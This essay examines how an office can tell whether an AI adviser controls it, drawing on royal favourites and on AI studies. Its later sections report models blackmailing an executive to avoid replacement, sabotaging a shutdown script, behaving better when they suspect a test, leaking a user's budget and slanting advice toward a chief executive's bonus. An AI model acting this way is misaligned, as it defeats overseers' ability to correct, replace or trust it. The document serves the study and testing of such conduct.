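People judge experts they cannot follow by their results. A patient need not understand surgery to ask how many of a surgeon's patients recovered. An office can do the same with an AI adviser by asking it to attach a probability to events that will soon happen or not, and keeping the score. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result:

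score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here p is the probability the adviser gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an adviser gives ten events a probability of 80% and eight of them happen, the score is 0.16. If the adviser had given them 95%, the score would be about 0.18, so the measure penalises overconfidence even when the adviser is right that the events are more likely than not.

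Scoring advisers' forecasts works best for frequent events with quick results, such as next week's hospital admissions. To have an 80% chance of telling an adviser who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time, an office would need about 290 forecasts from each. It could collect that many on hospital admissions within a year or two, but wars are too rare. Many important results also arrive after the minister has left office. And if the governor dredges the north harbour, she can score the adviser's forecast for it, but she can't check whether dredging the south harbour would have been better.

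A leader may also make a prediction come true by acting on it. If the adviser predicts that a colleague will turn disloyal and the leader stops inviting him to meetings, the colleague may well turn disloyal.

An adviser with a good forecasting score, like one who passes a spot check, can still give slanted advice. The adviser could forecast hospital admissions honestly for years and slant only the advice that nobody can score. An office should therefore keep separate records by subject, and not treat a good record on hospitals as evidence about harbours.

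### Having rival advisers argue

A second adviser can make judging easier by finding the weak point in the first adviser's case. Suppose an AI recommends a flood barrier to a governor based on a 200-page model, and a rival adviser points out that the model's rainfall figures stop in 1998. The governor cannot evaluate the model, but she can check the date in the appendix. Louis XIII had a similar advantage in 1630, because Marillac could tell him what burdens Richelieu's policy would impose.

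Researchers who work on AI debate hope to use this effect by having systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The approach fails if the dispute ends at a point the judge cannot check. If the two advisers agree about the rainfall but disagree about which statistical method suits it, the governor again cannot judge between them and may side with whoever sounds better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a truthful rival with two good points could lose to an adviser who makes 37 claims.

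Limiting both sides to a few short points, each with a source, might help. The experiments showed that this sort of limit removes much of an AI's persuasive advantage, but they did not test whether people then judge more accurately. A short case may also leave out something important.

The rival also has to know enough to find the fault and be able to report it. Two copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes. Rushing adds that rival systems might collude, or might never see each other's work. Even an open disagreement may do little good, because the leader could dismiss it as a glitch, or pick one AI and trust it from then on. Rushing also expects leaders who distrust these systems to lose to faster ones who don't. That would matter in a war or an election campaign, but a planning department has no competitor to beat and can usually wait a week for a second opinion.

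### What to ask

The most useful question is whether anyone on the staff can explain why the advice is right. A fluent answer isn't enough, because staff can simply repeat the adviser's explanation. The assessor should choose ten recent recommendations, switch the system off, and ask the officials responsible what would have to change for the opposite recommendation to be correct. For example, an official who understands the advice to build a flood barrier might answer that it would not be worth building if the river authority went ahead with its reservoir upstream.

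The assessor can then change one important fact in each file and ask the officials which way the recommendation should move. Afterwards, a specialist from outside the office works out the answer independently. If the officials are usually right, someone in the office can judge the advice, and the leader can reasonably delegate to that person. If they can only repeat the adviser's reasons, the assessor should sort the ten files by subject, because officials may understand the budget but not energy policy.

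For subjects that nobody can explain, the assessor should ask how the office would discover a bad recommendation. It is evidence against control by the adviser if the office has a long record of scored forecasts on the same subject, a rival who has changed the leader's mind at least once by pointing to something the staff could check, or a default it could accept. If the office has none of these and still follows the advice, the leader, however able, is not delegating knowingly, which is strong evidence that the adviser is in control.

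## Does the adviser have aims and followers of its own?

Officials who cannot check their adviser might still hope that it does not want to take advantage of them. Favourites were ambitious and had followers who helped them get what they wanted. Software has no estates to recover or relatives to promote, so it may look safer for that reason alone.

### Lerma and the favourite's favourites

In the 1570s Francisco Gómez de Sandoval, the future Duke of Lerma, had one estate, large debts and little influence, according to Humanities' *The King's Favorite* (2008). In the following decade he used gifts and constant flattery to try to win over the prince who would become Philip III of Spain. Other courtiers tried to keep him away, but some of the prince's servants helped him. Lerma arranged secret messages and found ways to be in the prince's company. When Philip became king in 1598, he publicly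 named Lerma his most trusted counsellor.

Lerma then collected posts in the royal household, including one that let him attend the king at any hour, as Digital History's *Lerma and the beginning of the valimiento* explains. He moved the court to Valladolid, partly to get Philip away from his wife, grandmother and aunt, who all opposed Lerma. MacKay writes in *Lerma, Francisco Gómez De Sandoval y Rojas, 1st Duke of* that by 1612 Lerma was the only intermediary between the king and the institutions of government. Philip had ordered the Council of State to obey him in all matters, and Lerma's signature carried the same weight as the king's.

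Lerma could not watch a whole government alone, so he gave offices to friends and relatives. People called the most prominent of them the favourite's favourites. One was Lerma's secretary, Rodrigo Calderón, who worked hard where Lerma was lazy and became secretary of the king's chamber. A follower in that post could tell his patron who had asked to see the king, and could make life difficult for anyone who caused trouble. Relatives in other offices could stop a complaint from going further. Enforcement may have extended to murder, since Calderón later admitted to a part in one in 1614, though he confessed under torture.

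The same followers made enemies for Lerma. Giving a post to a cousin disappointed everyone else who wanted it, and the corruption charges against his clients damaged him too. A friar and a prioress close to the queen worked to undermine Calderón, and when she died in 1611 his enemies accused him of having bewitched her. Calderón had to leave the country for a time that year, which MacKay considers an important step towards Lerma's fall. By 1618 Lerma's rivals included his son, who took his place. Lerma had just become a cardinal, which protected him from prosecution, but the next government had Calderón beheaded in Madrid's main square.

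It is less clear that Lerma controlled Philip. Many contemporaries thought the king had in effect abdicated, but recent historians disagree, and MacKay warns that the evidence is scanty. The essay in Humanities argues that Lerma and his successors did not try to weaken the king's powers. Louis XIV refused to have a chief minister, but he saw that one might protect the crown, because such a minister wants to preserve the king's rights "as a possession that he enjoys in your name". Lerma's ambition gave him reasons both to rob the king and to keep him on the throne. An AI adviser has neither reason, since it would lose no estates if the government fell.

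An AI adviser cannot appoint anyone, but some people may still come to owe their position to it. The team that runs it depends on its budget, the official who championed it needs it to succeed, and a junior clerk may be unable to do the job without it. They would defend it for their own reasons. Customers persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, though it had given none of them a job. An AI adviser probably has fewer dedicated enemies than Lerma, whose rivals hoped to take his place and had good reason to look for his mistakes.

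An assessor should therefore ask who would lose a job, a budget or their standing if the office dropped the system, and who writes the reports on how well it works. If these are the same people, the system has something close to the protection that Lerma's clients gave him. Regular reports by someone who would gain from finding faults are evidence against the system having control.

### Officials without heirs

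Rulers have long looked for advisers without ambition. Chinese emperors employed eunuchs in the inner palace, and *Eunuchs in Ancient China* (Cartwright, 2017) explains that they were trusted because they could not father children who might found a rival dynasty and, unlike ministers, had no power base or loyalties outside the court. An AI adviser now looks safe for much the same reasons, since it has no family and no party.

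The argument failed badly in China. In 124 the eunuchs of the Han dynasty put a child they had chosen on the throne. In 159 they helped Emperor Huan win a dispute within the ruling family, and he gave noble titles to five of them. When officials and students protested against their power, the eunuchs had many protesters imprisoned and 100 executed. In 189 they murdered a general because he was planning to purge them, and his followers then killed every eunuch in the palace.

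By the ninth century, the eunuchs who commanded the Tang palace army were enthroning and murdering emperors. One emperor approved a plan to purge them in 835, but they struck first and killed more than 1,000 people. Ming eunuchs built their own bureaucracy, which had 12,000 employees by the end of the fifteenth century. Wei Zhongxian became the most notorious of the Ming eunuchs.

The Ottoman sultans relied on the kizlar agha, chief of the eunuchs who guarded the imperial harem. Most holders of the office came from East Africa as slaves. The historian Jane Hathaway suggests that the court preferred them to free subjects partly because they had no family ties in the empire. Only the kizlar agha could carry messages between the sultan and the grand vizier, the head of the government. From 1586 he also managed the charitable foundations that supported Mecca and Medina, which brought him a large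 income.

After dismissal, kizlar aghas usually went to Egypt, where they owned property and stayed in touch with their successors. In 1731 a grand vizier tried to make the kizlar agha, Beshir Agha, retire. Beshir had the support of the sultan's mother, and the grand vizier lost his post instead. The office declined for good in the 1830s, when Sultan Mahmud II gave the foundations to a new ministry.

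These rulers had removed one motive for seizing power, but a eunuch could still want money, respect or safety, and he had colleagues who wanted the same things. Scholars who despised eunuchs shaped much of the Chinese record, so some of the stories are probably unfair, but the palace army and the foundations were real. The history shows that a ruler who feels sure of an adviser's motives may hand over an army or a treasury without much thought. It doesn't show that something with no desires would develop them. The kizlar agha's power grew when he gained the foundations and ended when he lost them, although his family ties stayed the same. An assessor would therefore learn more from a list of what the adviser can do than from an account of what it wants.

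### Why insecure rulers chose less able ministers

Some rulers thought hard about their advisers' motives and chose less competent advisers as a result. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a vizier (a ruler's chief minister) can defend the ruler against an enemy or change sides. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the enemy will win, which makes him more useful to the ruler but also better at recognising when he would gain from betrayal.

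Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of plots would succeed if the vizier joined them. He gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds, loses 20 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 if he stays loyal. Joining is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above two in three. A vizier who cannot tell a strong plot from a weak one always sees a 25% chance, so he never joins. Now take a vizier who recognises either kind correctly 90% of the time. When he thinks a plot is strong, the chance that he is right is:

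(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75

The vizier therefore joins the plot. With these numbers, betrayal becomes his better choice once his judgement is right more than about 86% of the time, so a ruler who wants to be safe has to hire someone less accurate. If the ruler is weaker and half of all plots would succeed, the limit falls to about 67%, which means a less secure ruler can safely employ only a less able vizier. Promising the vizier a reward for loyalty has a limited effect, because a ruler who has lost the throne cannot pay it.

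In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls his model of the vizier a "toy model", good for illustrating a point but often impractical for precise estimates. The model also leaves out the possibility that the vizier wants the throne for himself. *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, by Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, includes this possibility. In its model, able agents bring the ruler more income but are a greater threat and have more reason to attempt a coup.

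*Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach's preview of that work, describes three kinds of ruler. A bumbling ruler, like Idi Amin of Uganda, has no regular deputy because he could not be confident of beating one in a contest for power. Most rulers who do have a deputy choose somebody of middling ability, as Stalin did with Molotov. Only a very able ruler can risk having a very able deputy, as Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him as president of Turkey. These examples illustrate the theory but do not test it.

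### An adviser that cannot take the throne

An AI adviser cannot become king, and it could not enjoy the estates or titles a plotter might offer. A ruler who believes this has no reason to avoid the most capable system, and he can show it papers he would have hidden from a clever minister. The people he governs might benefit, since insecure rulers have often chosen mediocre ministers.

But the fear of betrayal also kept weak rulers away from advisers far abler than themselves. In Gehlbach's account, Amin has no right-hand man, while İnönü serves Atatürk, who was well able to judge him. With AI, a ruler like Amin could have the same adviser as a ruler like Atatürk. The gap in ability would be widest for the rulers who are worst at judging advice, and those rulers would also have lost their old reason for caution. This follows from simple models, and nobody seems to have measured whether leaders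 trust software more because it cannot replace them. Some may distrust it for other reasons, such as fear that it is secretly loyal to someone else.

An AI adviser may also help an enemy without changing sides. Anyone who wanted a vizier's help had to offer him something, whereas a forged document may be enough to sway an AI adviser. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that act for one party and deal with information from others. In a rental negotiation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease limits. In financial advice, it changed its recommendations after reading invented endorsements and false claims of urgency, even though it had information on how much ready cash the user needed.

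Training can reduce how much information a model leaks. When Huang and colleagues trained small models against a simulated opponent, leakage in single exchanges fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. An adviser that deals only with ministry staff has fewer chances to leak, but it may still read a report that a lobbyist wrote to influence it. An assessor can test for this by adding a false endorsement to a harmless test file and checking whether the recommendation changes. If it does, an outsider could steer the ruler through the adviser, even if the adviser has no aims of its own.

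### Helping the boss at the company's expense

Lerma's critics accused him of using the king's authority to enrich himself. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tests for the reverse, an AI adviser that favours its boss's private interest over the organisation's. Eight models from eight developers advised a fictional company on spending in 5,757 usable trials. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the forecast was $30,000 below that target, and in the others it was $40,000 above.

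The model had to recommend how much to spend on a research programme, a marketing campaign or a piece of equipment. Cutting research or marketing would raise this year's operating income but probably reduce later profits. Spending on equipment would not affect operating income, so it served as a check. In every case, So and Imas told the model to be objective. They also told it that it reported to the chief executive, to the board or to an outside auditor.

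When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts to research and marketing by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, or about $6,000 of the $75,000 research budget. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. Recommendations on the equipment did not detectably change.

Even an adviser with no loyalty to the chief executive might reasonably react to a missed target, so the important figure is the 3.8-point difference between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor. Its p-value was 0.065 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and 0.129 on the more usual two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.1 to 8.6 points, so the result is suggestive but could be due to chance.

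Five of the eight models made significantly larger cuts for the chief executive when the bonus was at risk. This proportion can't be generalised to other models, because So and Imas chose the eight after pilot runs to include some they expected to respond and some they did not. Some of the eight, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o4-mini, already had successors when the main trials ran in April 2026.

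A follow-up with four of the models gives better evidence of favouritism. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. Cuts rose by 12.2 points when the chief executive would benefit and by 4.2 when the other executive would. But they rose by 13.6 points when the target belonged to the whole company and nobody's bonus was involved, so the models may simply have given weight to any target that seemed to matter to the person they worked for.

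The remedy that worked best was telling the model that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation. This reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. Asking the model to consider everyone with a stake in the company made almost no difference.

An adviser that behaves this way does not control the chief executive. He gets what he wants and has little reason to complain, while the company bears the loss. In government, an adviser might recommend putting off an unpopular repair until after the minister's election and justify the delay on engineering grounds. The assessor should ask whether the office regards the minister or the ministry as the principal, then give the adviser pairs of files that differ only in whether the minister gains personally. If the advice changes between the two files, the ministry needs protection from the adviser, even if the minister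 does not.

### Do models pursue aims that nobody gave them?

The strongest laboratory evidence that models may protect interests of their own comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Lynch and colleagues published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the scenario. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and knew of no such behaviour in real use.

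Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind rewrote the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority over the remaining problems, and the sabotage stopped. The model had probably treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task, which it could have done without any aim of preserving itself.

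*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that research on AI scheming makes mistakes similar to those of the 1970s, when researchers who hoped to teach apes language read too much into striking anecdotes. These mistakes include weak controls and a readiness to describe a model's output as if it revealed beliefs and desires. A model trained on many stories about machines fighting for survival might continue such a story when a researcher supplies the opening.

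These objections make it doubtful that the models had lasting aims of their own. But when a system sabotages its own shutdown to finish a task, the behaviour is hard to dismiss whatever the reason. In July 2026, AI agents also coordinated with one another without permission during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, breaking rules during a task is very different from pursuing one ambition for decades and building a following to serve it, as Lerma did. There seems to be no documented case of a government's AI adviser doing anything like that.

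An office can test its adviser by asking it to assess a proposal to replace it, and then the same proposal about a different system that has the same record. It can run the same test with requests for a larger budget or access to more files. If the adviser regularly recommends keeping itself and replacing the other system, it is acting as though it had an interest in staying, and the office should stop using its advice on the subject. Equal treatment is fairly weak evidence against such an interest, because the adviser may recognise the test and behave differently. In Lynch and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much less often in runs where it wrote that the situation was probably a test.

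### Control that nobody sought

An AI adviser could gain control even if neither it nor anyone in the office aimed for this. Suppose a finance ministry tries two AI systems. One ends each summary with a list of passages for the official to check, which takes ten minutes. The other gives a finished answer, which staff prefer, so the ministry keeps that system. The next year, the ministry compares it with another that also drafts the reply, and again keeps the one that leaves people less to do.

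After the ministry has made four or five such choices, nobody opens the original files. Each system may have worked exactly as its developer intended, and none tried to discourage checking. The ministry selected for systems that have this effect, and it could do so without understanding how they produce it.

The adviser's lack of ambition can make this happen faster. Lerma spent years winning over a prince, and rivals contested much of what he gained afterwards. If a minister proposed to let a human aide read all the letters, manage the diary and draft the appointments, colleagues would wonder what the aide wanted. They may not ask this about software, and an official can give it access to the diary just to save an afternoon's work. The adviser could end up with most of the access Lerma had, without anyone resisting.

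An assessor should ask for a dated list of everything the system may read, write or send, showing who requested each permission and any objections. If the office has refused some requests and withdrawn permissions it no longer needed, that counts against the system having control over it. If the office has never done either, the assessor can adapt the earlier test of working without the system and ask the office to withdraw one important permission for a month. If the withdrawal caused the office serious trouble, that would be evidence of control, even if every permission on the list was granted for a sensible reason.

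## What changes when one adviser serves many rulers and can be copied?

Most favourites served only one ruler. While a favourite kept that ruler's trust, his rivals could do little against him, but once he lost it he had no other patron. An AI model may advise thousands of people at once, including some of the ruler's enemies. If one ruler stops using it, it still has its other users, so the threat of dismissal, which gave ministers a reason to advise well, is much weaker.

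### Ministers with a second paymaster

Rulers could be harsh with a favourite who seemed to be courting a second master. Shah Abbas I of Persia came to suspect his favourite, Farhad Beg, of plotting with the crown prince. In 1614 Abbas handed him over to the prince, who needed to prove his own loyalty, and Farhad Beg died before the end of the year.

Ministers who took money from a foreign court came closer to serving two rulers. Robert Cecil, Earl of Salisbury, was chief minister to James I of England. According to the biographical entry *Robert Cecil Earl of Salisbury*, Spain paid him £1,000 when the two countries made peace in 1604 and £1,500 the next year. In 1609 he asked for a larger pension and a separate payment for each piece of information. It is not clear that Spain gained much from these payments. In 1607 Cecil promised the government's support to English merchants who complained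 of Spanish ill-treatment, and in 1611 he opposed a marriage between the Prince of Wales and a Spanish princess.

Cecil also depended less on the king's affection than most favourites did. Infoplease's *Salisbury, Robert Cecil, 1st earl of* attributes his influence to his abilities, whereas Buckingham had a personal hold over the king. Cecil had negotiated secretly with James while Elizabeth I was still alive, so he had already prepared to serve her successor when she died. According to Croft's *The Reputation of Robert Cecil*, he later held three great offices at once, an unparalleled concentration of power.

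Even so, Cecil governed for only one king at a time. Nobody in Madrid sent him Philip III's papers and asked him what the king should sign. An AI model can read both governments' papers and advise them both, openly and on the same afternoon. But given Cecil's record, an assessor shouldn't assume that an adviser with a second client must favour that client, and has to look at the advice itself.

### When rivals and critics ask the same model

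Suppose a finance minister's AI adviser misses that a new pension formula underpays everyone born in one particular year. The opposition's researchers, a newspaper and the audit office all check the plan with the same model, which misses the error again. Harari expected a democracy's many institutions to protect it from manipulation by AI, but they protect it less if they all consult one model. Having many institutions still helps, because a journalist who asks what is wrong with the plan may get a better answer than a minister who asks for a summary.

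Rival governments could also receive the same advice. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared people with language models in games that rewarded players either for making the same choice or for making different ones. The models were far better than people at matching each other's choices and far worse at choosing differently. Similar advice would help two neighbouring provinces agree on a radio channel, but it would harm them if it led both to send people fleeing a flood over the same bridge.

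*Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) found in an experiment on competing firms that individual advice from an algorithm could be enough to produce results that looked like collusion, without any agreement between the firms. Governments bidding against each other for gas might welcome such an outcome, though the seller would not.

A shared model does not always give everyone the same advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested several models on diplomatic scenarios, changing which country was asking. The models generally recommended uncooperative actions to Russia, China and India more often than to the United States and Britain. Recommendations from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro differed by more than 10% between Russia and Britain. Some of this variation may be sensible, because countries have different interests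 and allies, but a government could be getting worse advice than its rival from the same product without knowing it.

Choosing a domestic company's model may not solve this. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) used United Nations voting records to place models alongside states, and found that a domestic company's model need not share its government's position. It recommends testing models against the government's policy papers on each subject.

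In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine objections to everyone using one algorithm in hiring, lending and criminal justice. They conclude that the common objections fail and that the better ones are not decisive. For instance, they doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that every employer will reject the same person.

That argument applies less well to government, where several institutions exist to catch one another's mistakes. An assessor should therefore list the people who are supposed to find faults in the leader's decisions and ask how each one works. If they all start from the same model's summary, the leader is less likely to learn that it is slanted, which is evidence of control. It is evidence against control if the auditors still read the original files.

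### Small effects on many people

A model used by many people can have a large influence without controlling any of them. Suppose a favourite settles all 2,000 decisions that a king makes in a year. Suppose also that a model advises 5,000 officials, who each make 200 decisions a year, and changes the outcome of only 1 in 100. It changes 10,000 decisions a year, five times the favourite's total, but only two per official. These effects add up only if the model pushes in a consistent direction. If half the changes raise spending and half lower it, they roughly cancel out.

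In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The AI had instructions to persuade, and most of its effect later faded. An ordinary AI adviser would therefore probably move each person much less, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week.

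There is little evidence so far that shared advice has changed what people believe on this scale. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but movement towards the true outcome explained the shift. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, and few can have relied on ChatGPT in its first months.

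A single office could hardly detect a small bias. If an unbiased adviser would recommend the more expensive option in 50% of files and this one does so in 52%, the bias would add four such recommendations in 200 files on average, but chance alone commonly shifts the count by seven. If fifty offices pooled 10,000 files, the bias would add 200 on average, and chance commonly shifts the count by only about 50. The offices would still need to know what an unbiased adviser would have recommended. They could perhaps estimate this from files that officials decided without AI.

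### What a second opinion is worth

A leader who doubts one AI adviser can ask a second, just as a ruler who doubted one minister could ask another. The second opinion helps less the more the two advisers tend to be wrong on the same questions, a tendency called correlated error.

Suppose two advisers answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of questions. If their errors have a correlation ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always err together, the chance becomes:

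P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. The table shows this invented case at four levels of correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Advisers disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

If two advisers' errors are independent, their agreement cuts the leader's risk of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, agreement cuts the risk only to 6.9%, yet the advisers agree more often, so the leader seems to have more reason to feel sure. When the first adviser is wrong, the second catches the mistake 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 36% of the time if the correlation is 0.6.

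### How often different models make the same mistakes

The figure of 0.6 is close to what researchers have measured for some of the best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

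n(effective) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, so the second and third together added less than half of one independent opinion. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent opinions from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models made different mistakes. But an independent adviser may still be too inaccurate to help. A majority vote of the enlarged group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

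Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same pattern in a much larger set of more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Coming from the same company raised this rate by about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models agreed most when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more alike as models improve.

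Asking more models may therefore add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, so a minister who followed it would have done worse than one who knew to ask the best single model, which was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

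These figures could exaggerate the problem. The studies mostly use exam-style questions, and if a question's official answer is wrong, every good model will seem to make the same error. This matters most for the best models, which make few other errors. Spiro reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But two forecasters who always say 50% would have a correlation of 1 on that measure, because their errors would be identical. Human advisers who went to the same university and read the same newspapers also share mistakes. Nobody seems to have compared a cabinet's advisers with a set of models on the same policy questions.

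There may be better ways to choose a second adviser than by its maker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the answers of 38 models using a file-compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers compressed together take up little more space than one model's answers alone, the models share many patterns. After adjusting for the mix of characters each model used, agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was about half as high in the pairs that differed most as in the pairs that differed least. The relationship was weak, but it held on all ten sets of test questions.

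How readily each model reaches a verdict may matter too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family shared at least as many errors with the first judge as one from the same family. Checking helped most when one model reached verdicts readily and the other did not, though this comes from six arrangements of small models.

An office can test how often two advisers err on the same files by giving both 200 of its own closed files where the right answer is now known. If each adviser gets 20 wrong, the office should expect both to be wrong on about two of the same files if their errors are independent, and on about 13 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. A result near two is good evidence that the second adviser is a check on the first, at least for that kind of file. If the result is near 13, buying from a second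 supplier has added little protection.

### Asking many copies the same question

Copying also gives a leader a way to test the adviser that no king had. Louis XIII could not find out what Richelieu would have told the king of Spain about Pinerolo, because Richelieu knew who was asking and probably knew which answer Louis hoped for. An office can start a hundred fresh copies of an AI adviser, with no memory of earlier questions, and give each one the same file with a single detail changed.

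Suppose a governor wants to know whether her adviser's support for the north harbour is sincere. Her staff give the engineers' reports to 20 copies of the adviser without naming anyone, and 18 recommend the north. They give the same reports to another 20 but add that the governor prefers the south, and only 7 recommend the north. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the adviser is changing its advice to please her. Smaller effects take more copies to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for the north from 90% to 80%, the staff would need about 200 copies for each version of the question, which would still cost little to run.

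Testers have to change a detail that should not affect the advice. Advice to an island and a landlocked country ought to differ, so changing the country's name tests several things at once. Changing only the minister's name, or the answer the minister hopes for, is a cleaner test.

Even unaltered copies can be useful. If 11 of 20 choose the north harbour and 9 the south, the leader learns that the adviser has no firm view, which a single fluent answer would have hidden. But if all 20 agree, they may all be wrong, since they share the same training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to have high confidence in it. The test was small and exploratory, but it illustrates why agreement among copies is weak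 evidence that an answer is true.

The test also misses any slant that doesn't depend on the altered detail, such as a tendency to favour large construction companies whoever is asking. Fresh copies may also behave differently from an adviser that has spent a year with the governor. The office can copy the adviser along with its stored conversations, but these will be full of her opinions, which will make it hard to hide who she is.

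Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiment, so an adviser might be most impartial when a file looks artificial. Staff can reduce this risk by altering real files from the previous month and mixing them in with ordinary work. Each copy sees only one version, so it cannot compare them to find the detail that changed. If the advice barely differs between versions, that shows only that staff found no slant of the kind they looked for. A large difference is much stronger evidence, because it shows that an irrelevant detail changed the advice.

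### Getting rid of a model

Dismissing a favourite could be dangerous, as Tiberius knew when he moved against Sejanus, and a favourite in exile might still have friends at court. An office can switch off an AI adviser in a day and switch it back on if that proves a mistake, whereas a ruler could not undo an execution.

When a ruler dismissed a favourite, the successor was a different man with his own friends and opinions, even if he was a relative, like Olivares's nephew Haro. But an AI model's successor may have been trained on much of the same text and in much the same way. Changing developers may not help either. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. A ministry that replaced its AI adviser for overlooking a type of fraud could therefore get another that overlooks it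 too.

Users' habits also outlast the model. Officials who have stopped opening the original files will probably not start again when a new model replaces the old one. When one ministry drops a model, the newspapers, the opposition and the other ministries may go on using it, and only the developer can change every copy at once.

Before replacing an adviser, an office should collect the mistakes that led to the decision and give the candidate the same files. If the old adviser made 50 known mistakes and the new one repeats 35, the replacement would correct only 15 of them. If the new one repeats five, the change is probably worthwhile, though the office should also look for new mistakes. A ministry that cannot work without AI and can find no candidate without the same faults gains little from being able to dismiss its adviser.

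### Who gets the advice

If sharing one adviser has these drawbacks, a leader might prefer an exclusive one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, warns that if AI advice becomes far better than any human's, only the heads of AI companies, or influential people in one country, might have access to it. Such exclusive access would make it hard for others to hold them to account, and power could become extremely centralised. The paper favours giving as many people as possible access to AI advice, but not to dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

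Governments can also be the ones excluded. The paper noted in 2025 that British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. A lobbyist might therefore have a better AI adviser than the minister they are lobbying.

If everyone uses the same model, no leader has a monopoly on good advice, but everyone's advice has the same biases. The public would be safest with wide access to several good advisers that make different mistakes, but the evidence on correlated error suggests this will be hard to arrange.

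Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that even if everyone had a loyal AI adviser, people could still gradually lose influence, because companies and states would have AI advisers too. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever person can sometimes outwit them. A person with a cheaper AI will probably lose to a company that can pay for a much more capable one.

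Kulveit adds that limiting everyone to equally capable systems would not be enough, because a company's many AI advisers can share information and pursue one plan, while citizens' advisers serve people who want different things. He thinks personal advisers would help somewhat, but that citizens would also need a state that aims to keep them powerful.

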